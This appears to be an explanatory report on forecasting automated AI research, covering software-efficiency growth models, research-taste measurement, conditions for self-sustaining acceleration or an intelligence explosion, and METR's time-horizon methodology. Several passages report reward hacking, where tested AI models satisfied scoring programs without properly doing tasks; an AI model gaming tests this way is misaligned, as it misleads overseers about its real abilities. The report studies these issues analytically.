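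| Change during the year | Calculation | Effect on the growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour doubles | 2<sup>0.21</sup> | × 1.16 |
| Automation rises from 37.5% to 60% | (0.625 / 0.404)<sup>0.21</sup> | × 1.10 |
| Compute grows 2.6-fold | 2.6<sup>0.69</sup> | × 1.93 |
| Improvements get harder to find | 5<sup>−0.65</sup> | × 0.35 |
| All four together | | × 0.86 |

The growth rate falls from 1.61 to 1.39 in natural-logarithm units, or from 5× to 4× per year. Treating the year as a single step slightly exaggerates the fall, because software efficiency does not quite reach 5 if its growth slows during the year. If the calculation uses small steps instead, the rate at the end of the year is about 4.3×.

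Research output has risen 2.5-fold, but the problems have become 2.8 times harder. Most of the rise in output comes from compute, and automation contributes less than hiring does. If β were below about 0.56, which is well within Kwa's range, the same inputs would have sped up software progress.

If the company stopped adding people and chips, the growth rate of software efficiency would be proportional to S<sup>αv−β</sup> far above the midpoint of the automation curve, because 1/(1 − f) grows in proportion to S<sup>v</sup> there. Progress could then accelerate only if αv were greater than β. The highest value of αv in Kwa's ranges is 0.23 and the lowest value of β is 0.3, so his model never produces an acceleration that can continue without growing inputs. Kwa acknowledges this limit. Because it follows from his equations and parameter ranges, his forecasts are not evidence that such an acceleration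 is impossible.

### What a coding curve leaves out

A coding curve leaves out research taste, which the AI Futures Model treats separately. In that model, research effort is the number of experiments a company can complete multiplied by taste, so doubling taste doubles research effort. Suppose AI directs the research and its taste doubles m times for each doubling of effective compute. If the number of people and chips stays fixed, the growth rate of software efficiency S is then proportional to S<sup>m−β</sup>, even if coding gets no faster. If m is greater than β, progress keeps accelerating until it approaches some limit. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

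Forecasters used to set m by judgement. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure taste separately from coding ability. It gave 20 AI models eight open-ended research tasks in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning. Each model chose experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second AI wrote the code in every run. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. The study also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and compared each model with the best expert on each task. By this measure, a model that needs half as much compute as the expert to reach the same score has twice the taste.

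Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3 times the expert level (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The multiplier for leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends probably differ because scores improve slowly late in a run, so a small advantage in score can correspond to a large saving in compute. The faster trend is the right one for a company whose main shortage is compute, but it does not mean that AI's discoveries are improving that fast.

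The tasks also cover only part of taste, because the models did not have to choose a research problem and had a quick, reliable way to score their attempts. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. They also had an AI examine 540 of the models' submissions for new ideas, and it found no component that was absent from the published literature. It found none in the human experts' submissions either, so the tasks may not require new ideas.

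When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's parameters from August 2026, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the parts of taste they did not measure improve just as quickly, and that results from one chip apply to research that uses many thousands.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

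Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask the question more generally. They define self-sustaining acceleration as AI progress that speeds up without growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Their condition multiplies the strengths of three links in the loop:

(return to research) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to software efficiency) > 1

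Each strength is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when its input rises by 1%. They use 1 for the return to research, because software efficiency and research inputs both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and estimate that it rises by 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of software efficiency. The remaining link must therefore be stronger than 1/6.5, so each point on the index must add more than about 15% to research effort.

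Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence for that link, so they made a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold uplift from a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They conclude that the loop is not currently strong enough to sustain itself, but that it appears to be getting stronger.

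The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they point out, and uplift in people's work overstates the gain in research as a whole. Both suggest the true figure is below 9%. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI was becoming more useful, so the most recent points may have been worth more.

The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. If software efficiency grows 5× a year, as Kwa assumes, and research inputs still triple, the threshold falls to 10.5%. At 10× a year, the best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter essay, it falls to 7.3%, below the estimated 9%. However, research inputs may now be growing much faster too, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding grew 100-fold in six months. The calculation therefore cannot reliably show whether AI companies are above or below the threshold. In a note for METR (2026),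 two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even if the loop passes the threshold, the acceleration may not last. Cunningham and colleagues describe growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the training process while another part stays the same. Amdahl's law applies here as well. If two necessary steps each use half the compute, cutting one step's compute to zero only doubles overall efficiency.

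Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, focus on what happens after full automation, when AI systems make up the whole research workforce. Humans no longer do the remaining work that limits growth in Kwa's model, and every software improvement lets a company run more AI systems or better ones. The result depends on whether this growing workforce outpaces diminishing returns, which it does if the return to research is above 1. They cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI research. If the return stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. But the limited evidence suggests that this could not happen if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, and nobody knows whether they do.

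Research taste could help with that shortage, because better-chosen experiments get more out of the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to the condition of Cunningham and colleagues. With this addition, the loop in a fully automated company would sustain itself for most of the plausible range of another parameter, γ, which measures how much a more capable AI gets out of each unit of the compute it runs on. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the loop would sustain itself only in the upper half of that range, and nowhere in the range once experiments take more than about 30% of spending.

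## How a time horizon is measured

The AI Futures Model relies on the time horizon, so errors in measuring the horizon carry over into the forecast. METR estimates a horizon by timing people on a set of tasks, having an AI attempt the same tasks several times, and fitting a curve to the AI's successes and failures. This worked fairly well while leading AIs still failed most of the longer tasks, but it works less well now that they complete most of METR's tasks.

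### Timing people and testing AI

Kwa and colleagues took their 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take between 1 and 30 seconds. Another 97 come from HCAST and take between one minute and 30 hours. These are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. The other seven, from RE-Bench, are research engineering problems with a nominal length of eight hours.

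For the longer tasks, METR timed contractors who averaged about five years of relevant experience. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. METR sets a task's length to the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. The geometric mean suits times that vary by multiples because one very slow attempt affects it less than it would an ordinary average.

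RE-Bench is an exception. People had eight hours to get the best score they could, and an AI passes if it matches the average score of those who worked for seven to nine hours. The eight hours is a time limit, and nobody measured how soon a person could have reached the passing score.

To test an AI, METR connects it to a scaffold, which is software that lets the AI run commands and see the results. Each AI in the original study attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked each attempt as a success or failure. METR now launches six attempts per task, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its web page for new measurements. Automatic searches and human reviewers then look for reward hacking, in which an AI satisfies the scoring program without doing the task properly.

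The scaffold can affect the result. When METR changed its testing software, the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78. Both changes were well within the margin of error, but o3's average score across tasks was significantly lower on the new software.

### Fitting the success curve

METR's formula for an AI's success curve is

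p = σ( b ( log<sub>2</sub> h − log<sub>2</sub> t ) )

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task and h is the AI's 50% horizon. The slope, b, is how much the log-odds of success fall each time the task's length doubles.

METR chooses the h and b that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Some tasks are close variants of each other, such as building crosswords of different sizes, so METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family. A family of nine tasks therefore counts as much as three unrelated tasks.

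The p in the formula is the average success rate over all tasks of a given length, and the rate on an individual task can be far from it. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon of a little over two hours is in the middle of this range, but its success rate was close to 50% on few of these tasks.

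To estimate the uncertainty, METR draws at random from its existing task families, allowing repeats, then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task. It refits the curve to the new sample and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval. If METR happened to choose unusually easy hour-long tasks, every AI's horizon would be too long, so Kwa and colleagues trust the growth rate more than any single horizon.

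### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

The slope determines the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. An 80% chance is 1.386 logits, so putting p = 0.8 into the formula gives

log<sub>2</sub>( h<sub>50</sub> / h<sub>80</sub> ) = 1.386 / b

On the original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The ratio between them is 10.7, or 3.4 doublings, so the slope is about 0.4 logits per doubling of task length. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's horizons as 137 and 25 minutes, taken from METR's report on that model. GPT-5's ratio is only 5.5, and its slope is 0.56.

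GPT-5's 50% horizon was less than half that of Opus 4.5, but their 80% horizons were nearly the same. Extending the two curves to 98% reverses the order, giving GPT-5 a horizon of about 70 seconds and Opus 4.5 one of about 22 seconds. This reversal is probably an artefact of the fitted slopes. METR does not report horizons at 99% because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

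The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account of why success falls with length. Suppose an AI has the same small risk, λ, of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. Its chance of success is then e<sup>−λt</sup> for a task of t minutes, which makes the 50% horizon 0.693/λ and the 80% horizon 0.223/λ. The ratio between them is 3.1, whatever the AI's ability. Opus 4.5, with a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, would therefore have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, more than three times what METR measured.

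The risk of failure can still be constant within each task if it differs between tasks. Tasks on which an AI is prone to mistakes lower its average success rate even at short lengths, while tasks that suit it keep the average up at long lengths, so the combined curve falls more gently. This explanation fits GPT-5's record of always succeeding on some two-hour tasks and always failing on others.

Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, develops the idea of accumulating risk. Cozmin Ududec, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, divides a task into n steps that an AI must all do well enough. If p<sub>i</sub> is its chance of managing step i after managing the earlier ones, its chance of completing the task is

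p<sub>1</sub> × p<sub>2</sub> × … × p<sub>n</sub> = exp( −( s<sub>1</sub> + s<sub>2</sub> + … + s<sub>n</sub> ) ), where s<sub>i</sub> = −ln p<sub>i</sub>

The quantity s<sub>i</sub> is the surprisal of a step, and it is zero if success is certain. If every step has the same surprisal, the total grows in proportion to length, which gives Ord's constant risk. Ududec instead lets the total grow as a power of length, t<sup>α</sup>, with further terms for the AI and the task. Without the task terms, the ratio of the two horizons becomes 3.1<sup>1/α</sup>. A ratio of 10.7 requires α to be about 0.48, so a task twice as long would have only about 40% more total surprisal.

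Ududec designed the model to explain three puzzles in METR's data. One is that 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate, although 80% success seems a much more demanding standard. Kwa and colleagues measured doubling times of 207 and 204 days, respectively. The rates match whenever better AI moves the success curve to the right without changing its shape, and Ududec's curve does this if α is the same for every AI.

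The other two puzzles concern the errors left over after METR's fit. If task length and one horizon per AI explained all the systematic variation, these errors would be unrelated. Ududec found that groups of AIs did unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks, and that groups of tasks also had related errors. His model removed the pattern among AIs but left the one among tasks, which he could not explain. Some feature of the tasks other than length therefore seems to affect how hard they are for AI.

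### The January 2026 table

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a revised suite of 228 tasks. The revision added 73 tasks, removed 15, and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

| AI model | 50% horizon in minutes, original suite (95% interval) | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) |
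| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44 to 144) | 101 (58 to 170) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) |

The new tasks lowered the estimates for the oldest models and raised those for the newest, which made growth look faster.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time, original suite | Doubling time, revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
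| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row hardly changes, partly because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of retesting them. METR thinks the revised suite is better, but it had no strict rule for choosing tasks and believes the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of period. A horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, is about five doublings beyond Opus 4.5's 320 minutes. AI would reach it in mid-2028 if the horizon doubled every 197 days, and in early 2027 if it doubled every 89 days.

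Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give a reason to doubt that these doublings are comparable. They reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. They used one flexible curve, shared by all the AIs, to convert the time a task takes humans into difficulty. This curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

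Part of the recent growth may have come from crossing this easy stretch. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of only about five minutes, so a trend that begins with similar models includes most of the stretch. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but a forecaster who assumes that future doublings will be as easy as those of 2024 could overestimate the pace of progress.

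The flat stretch may result from how METR timed people. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Two tasks can therefore have similar lengths even if the work itself is much harder in one.

### Readings near the end of the suite

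Claude Opus 4.6 came two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March she considered this much too conservative. She does not take the 12 hours literally, but even the bottom of the interval is about the same as METR's central estimate for Opus 4.5.

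In March, METR (2026) also corrected a mistake in its fitting. A penalty on steep slopes had made every success curve too shallow. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and generally raised 80% horizons. The January table predates this correction, so its figures for the newest models are probably somewhat high.

METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May and put its horizon at "at least 16 hours". It gave a lower bound because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. If an AI succeeds at more than half of the longest tasks, the 50% point is beyond the data, and the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) had already described the revised suite as nearly saturated.

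Reward hacking adds another uncertainty. METR published three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored attempts in which the AI had cheated. An AI that cheats might or might not have been able to do the task honestly, so it is unclear whether to mark the attempt as a pass or a fail.

### How a better AI can get a shorter horizon

In March, METR found that better results can lower the fitted time horizon. When it changed every failure in Opus 4.6's results on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

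This happens because the fit heavily penalizes surprising failures, and an AI sometimes fails a task that should be very easy. If the curve gives it a 99.9% chance of success, a failure lowers the log-likelihood (the measure of how well a curve matches the results) by 6.9, compared with 0.7 if the predicted chance is 50%. The best fit is therefore a shallower curve. With few long tasks to constrain it, this curve crosses 50% at too long a task length and 80% at too short a one. Removing the failures on easy tasks allows a steeper curve, so the 50% horizon falls and the 80% horizon nearly doubles to more than two hours.

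One remedy is to give all AIs the same slope. METR compared about a dozen methods by leaving out a family of tasks, fitting the curve to the remaining tasks, and predicting the results for the missing family. The common slope gave the best predictions. It also brings the gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons back to about the size that Kwa and colleagues found for earlier models. The 80% horizons below, and the 50% horizon in the second row, are back-calculated from METR's published adjustments.

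| Fit for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own slope | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 10.3 | 0.41 |
| Slope common to all AIs | 8.4 hours | 1.6 hours | 5.2 | 0.58 |

Much of the apparent unreliability of recent models at 80% may therefore come from how the curve is fitted. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon, 5.2, is still well above the 3.1 that a constant risk of failure predicts. A Weibull curve, the kind Ududec's model implies, predicted the missing results about as well as METR's usual logistic curve, so it is not yet possible to tell from the data which account of failure is right.

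A few tasks can change the measured horizon as much as the choice of curve can. METR keeps most of its tasks private, and without the public ones the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from the five RE-Bench tasks in the revised suite. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on several of them, and on one, a problem in training a chatbot, the success rate rose from zero to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. Even so, a few problems about making programs run faster or score better strongly affect a number that forecasters apply to coding as a whole.

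### What human time measures

METR has human completion times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or longer. Its staff estimated the others, sometimes with an expert's help. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of task lengths in the whole suite come from an expert's judgement.

METR checked its estimates of task length against tasks that people later completed. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the length based on human times, and about 80% of single human attempts were within a factor of three. Errors of this size probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its length is overestimated. METR's attempt to correct for this reduced the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, to about 7.6 hours. METR considers the correction very uncertain and cannot rule out any reduction between zero and 60%.

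Other errors make the task lengths too short. METR counts only successful attempts, and often fewer than half of the attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. A task that takes most people two days but that one person solves in three hours would enter the suite as a three-hour task. When Kwa and colleagues fitted a success curve to the contractors, they got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, although METR was paying people to work for up to eight hours. They think this is too low, because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to another task. Still, an AI with an eight-hour horizon would score well above these contractors on the same measure.

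The amount of context a person has matters even more. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own code. The code's maintainers solved them 5 to 18 times faster. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. AI results were consistent with the contractors' times and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If this ratio held more widely, an AI with a ten-hour horizon would replace between 30 minutes and two hours of an experienced employee's work. The comparison covers only a few problems, so the ratio is a rough guide.

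The way tasks are timed can also change the measured growth rate. Kwa and colleagues applied their procedure to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems whose completion times engineers had estimated rather than measured. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models from the same year. They think the engineers underestimated how long the easiest problems take, which would have made the early models look weaker than they were and the later growth look faster.

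### A flatter curve for ordinary jobs

The steep fall in success with task length that METR found may not apply to other work. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested this with tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. They used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time, and wrote 12,078 examples covering 6,648 of them. Five of 41 AI models answered each example. Workers with relevant experience estimated how long the task would take a person and rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or higher means a manager would accept it without changes.

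The workers accepted 60% of the answers. For each tenfold increase in task length, success fell by 0.27 logits, or about 6.6 percentage points near the average. The same calculation on METR's data gives a fall of 1.08 logits. The study's title refers to this difference in steepness. When the curve is steep, improving AI goes from almost always failing at tasks of a certain length to almost always succeeding within a short time, like a crashing wave. When the curve is flat, success rises slowly on short and long tasks together, like a tide.

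Mertens and colleagues considered several explanations for the difference. Leaving out METR's shortest tasks changed its slope only from 1.08 to 0.99. Random errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference, and METR's check of its own estimates implies a factor of about two. Subject matter does not fully explain the difference either, because the slope for computer and mathematical jobs was only 0.29. Mertens and colleagues think the most likely cause is the kind of task, since METR's problems usually have a definite right answer.

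The design of the survey is another possible cause. Each example had to fit all the necessary information in a single prompt, and the AI had to answer in no more than 700 words. A task that takes a worker a week may take that long because of meetings, missing files and revisions, which such a prompt leaves out. If so, the AI was doing only a small part of the long tasks, and the curve for the complete tasks would be steeper. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the format excludes some parts of real work, but note that most answers were well below the word limit.

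The study also shows why a doubling time can mislead on its own. The length of task that AI could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than any trend in METR's January figures. But when the curve of success against task length is flat, a small rise in success greatly increases that length. Multiplying the curve's slope by the number of doublings per year gives the yearly gain in success on tasks of a fixed length.

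| Measurement | Slope per doubling of length | Doublings per year | Gain in logits per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | 0.08 | 4.4 | 0.36 |
| METR, slope of Opus 4.5 and trend since 2023 | 0.41 | 2.8 | 1.1 |

An AI that succeeds half the time on a type of task would reach 59% after a year at the first rate and 75% at the second. This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. If the trend continues, they expect AI to complete most of the text-based tasks in their data at success rates of 88% to 97% by 2030, and they consider this a fast scenario.

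### From benchmark tasks to real work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, automatic scoring and few penalties for a single mistake. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the AI works. Among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones, but it improved on them at about the same rate as on the less messy ones. This suggests messiness shortens the horizon without slowing its growth, at least within the limited range of messiness possible in automatically scored tasks. In later work, METR found that AI did substantially worse when its work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

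Data from inside AI companies may show slower growth. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that on real research tasks at OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. He attributes the gap to benchmarks that favour tasks a program can score. This evidence is closer to what the automation models need than METR's suite is, but it covers only about four months. Staff may also give AI harder or vaguer work as it improves, which would hold the measured horizon down even if the AI were getting better at any fixed set of tasks.

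METR tried to cover more of this work in its November 2026 update. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe those capabilities as increasingly hard to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

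## Deriving the time horizon from progress

The AI Futures Model uses the time horizon only to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. METR's trend shows how horizons have grown over time, so the model first converts it into a relationship between horizon and effective compute. It then extends that relationship to the horizon a forecaster thinks an Automated Coder must have. The estimate depends mostly on that required horizon and on whether future doublings of the horizon get easier, and there is little evidence about either.

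### From dates to effective compute

Halstead lists the steps in a comment below *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*:

1. The model simulates the growth of effective compute with human labour only. This is the human-only trajectory.
2. It matches the effective compute on each date with METR's trend for the horizon on that date, which gives a horizon for each level of effective compute.
3. It extends this curve until the horizon reaches the requirement for an Automated Coder.
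4. It reads off the effective compute at that point and makes this the level at which the automation curve reaches 100%.

Forecasters can also add a gap in effective compute after step 3 if they think an AI that reached the required horizon would still fall short of replacing every coder.

The model drops calendar time because the inputs to AI progress may not keep growing at their present rates. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan (AXRP's *50*, 2026), Lifland says that investment, chip production and hiring cannot keep growing this fast for many more years unless AI has automated much more work by then. AI could also speed up its own development. If horizons depend on effective compute, either change would alter the date when AI reaches a given horizon, but not the curve relating horizon to effective compute.

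One reader of the announcement doubted that this is an improvement. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is closer to a straight line when plotted against the date than against the industry's yearly revenue and investment. Another reader replied with a 2013 comparison of 62 technologies, in which cumulative production predicted costs slightly better than time did. The two methods usually agree while inputs grow steadily, so past data cannot show clearly which is right. They differ most when input growth changes, which is the case the forecasters want to cover.

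If AI is already speeding up research, the human-only trajectory can introduce an error. Actual effective compute will have grown faster than in the simulation, so the model will underestimate how much progress each recent doubling of the time horizon took. Its forecasts will be too early, because it includes AI's help when simulating the future. The AI Futures Project corrected this during 2026, when it judged that AI's contribution was no longer negligible.

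### The mathematics of the extension

Let d be the rise in ln E needed for the next doubling of the horizon, and let g be the doubling difficulty factor. The doubling after that needs dg, the one after that dg<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The total for n doublings is a geometric series:

rise in ln E = d + dg + dg<sup>2</sup> + … + dg<sup>n−1</sup> = d(1 − g<sup>n</sup>) / (1 − g)

If g is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of progress and the total is nd. The horizon H is then a power of effective compute, where H<sub>0</sub> and E<sub>0</sub> are today's values:

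H = H<sub>0</sub> × (E / E<sub>0</sub>)<sup>ln 2 / d</sup>

If effective compute grows by a constant multiple each year, so does the horizon. This exponential growth appears as a straight line on METR's chart. If g is above 1, each doubling is harder than the last, and the horizon grows slower than exponentially.

If g is below 1, growth is superexponential. The term g<sup>n</sup> shrinks towards zero as n rises, so even infinitely many doublings need a total rise of only d/(1 − g). Writing x for the rise in ln E since today and x<sub>∞</sub> for this limit, the horizon is

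H = H<sub>0</sub> × (1 − x/x<sub>∞</sub>)<sup>−k</sup>, where k = ln 2 / ln(1/g)

At g = 0.9, k is about 6.6, so the horizon has grown about 96-fold halfway to the limit and almost 4 million-fold nine tenths of the way there.

Forecasters derive d by multiplying their chosen value for the present doubling time by the current yearly growth in ln E. With a doubling time of 4 months and Kwa's growth rate of 2.6 a year, d is 0.87, so the next doubling requires 2.4 times the current effective compute.

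The time needed to reach a given horizon depends strongly on g. Suppose the 80% horizon is 3.1 hours today, the next doubling takes 4 months and ln E grows steadily. Suppose an Automated Coder needs a horizon of 125 work-years of 2,000 hours each, or 250,000 hours. That is about 81,000 times today's horizon, or 16.3 doublings, which take 65 months at g = 1 and 33 months at g = 0.9. The table also includes other values of g and a requirement of one work-year, which is 9.3 doublings away.

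| g | Months to 1 work-year | Months to 125 work-years | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 46 | 97 | Never |
| 1 | 37 | 65 | Never |
| 0.99 | 36 | 60 | 400 |
| 0.95 | 30 | 45 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 33 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 18 | 19 | 20 |

The horizon requirement matters much less when g is low. Raising it from one year to 125 years adds 28 months at g = 1, 8 months at g = 0.9 and about 2 months at g = 0.8.

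The difference is larger in effective compute, which is what the model passes on, than in months. At Kwa's growth rate, an Automated Coder in this example needs 1.4 million times today's effective compute if g is 1 and about 1,200 times if g is 0.9.

The extrapolation from 3.1 hours to 125 work-years is also very long, requiring more doublings than METR has recorded since 2019. Over that period, METR's 50% horizons rose from two seconds for GPT-2 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is 14.4 doublings.

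### Why doublings might get easier

Lifland told AXRP that he gives about 90% probability to superexponential growth. In the forecast he published with *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of April 2025, he had given 45% each to exponential and superexponential growth and 10% to slower growth. He had thought growth should be superexponential, but he saw little evidence for it and other people disagreed.

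The main argument that the time horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially assumes that AI will become better than the best human at coding tasks of every length. No task would then be long enough for a company to prefer a human, so the AI's horizon would be infinite, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* supports this with a comparison to people, whose ability seems to depend little on task length; teenagers, for example, regularly publish fan fiction longer than any Shakespeare play.

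Lifland's other argument is that extending the length of tasks an AI can complete requires fewer new skills when those tasks are already long. Going from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks means learning many separate skills. An AI that can complete a 100-year task already knows how to plan, check its progress and recover from mistakes, so it needs to learn little more for a 500-year task. Any improvement in these general skills also helps at many points within the same long task. Lifland admits that he has struggled to state this argument rigorously.

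He used this intuition to set g. He wrote down how hard he thought various increases in horizon were relative to each other, without looking at what his answers would imply for g, then chose the value that fitted them best. The two increases above are both fivefold, but the second begins 23.5 doublings after the first. The first needs about 12 times as much progress as the second if g = 0.9, and about 3.3 times as much if g = 0.95. Few people could say with confidence which ratio is closer to the truth, yet the choice changes the illustrative forecast for 125 work-years from 33 months to 45.

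Lifland also gave some weight to how well each value fits past data, but he is uneasy about this because his belief in an eventual infinite horizon does not depend on past data. The past data also do not show a steady ratio between doublings. In Nguyen and Fithian's reanalysis, the doublings between 2 and 30 minutes were easier than later ones, whereas g below 1 implies that later doublings are easier.

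The infinite-horizon argument gives even less information about the size of g. At g = 0.99, the horizon in the illustrative example becomes infinite only after 33 years, and it doubles about 16 times in the first five years, compared with 15 times under exponential growth. Growth could also be exponential for years and then change suddenly. Kokotajlo accepts that a forecaster could model it this way, with a gradually rising probability that the change has already happened. Lifland finds a sudden jump less plausible. He expects AI to improve most on the longest tasks during the transition, so that the success curve flattens before it stays above 80% at every task length.

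This prediction is testable in principle, although Lifland thinks the flattening may not have begun. METR fitted a flatter curve to Claude Opus 4.5, but this is weak evidence of flattening because the fitting method may have produced that shape. A real flattening would also be hard to detect because METR's suite has so few long tasks. Kokotajlo worries that by 2027 METR will have stopped measuring horizons because longer tasks cost too much to build, and that nobody will then be able to tell a steady exponential from a curve heading to infinity.

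### What a very long horizon would mean

Kwa accepts that there is a good argument for an eventual infinite horizon. In his note on limitations for METR, he objects that there is little data on how superexponential the growth will be, although this parameter can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. He also thinks that horizons of months or years are poorly defined. People usually work with others on months-long projects, whereas METR's tasks are self-contained. An AI with a three-year horizon might be able to replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or to do the whole job alone. METR has no tasks that involve a continuing exchange with a person, so its results do not show which of these the trend predicts.

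The AI Futures Project deals with this by imagining an extended version of METR's suite that includes much longer tasks. The trend then describes horizons on that imagined suite, but forecasters could imagine different extensions and estimate different horizons for the same AI.

Whether a time horizon can be infinite also depends on how success is defined. METR's 80% horizon is a fixed standard, so it is infinite only if an AI's accumulated risk of failure stays below 20% however long the task is. An AI could be much better than any person at century-long projects and still fail at a third of them. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog makes a related objection, that any finite system must have a finite horizon, however large. The infinite-horizon argument is stronger for a relative standard, based on whether a company would do better to use the AI or a human. Kokotajlo calls this the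 natural interpretation of a time horizon and thinks anyone who insists on exponential growth needs a different one.

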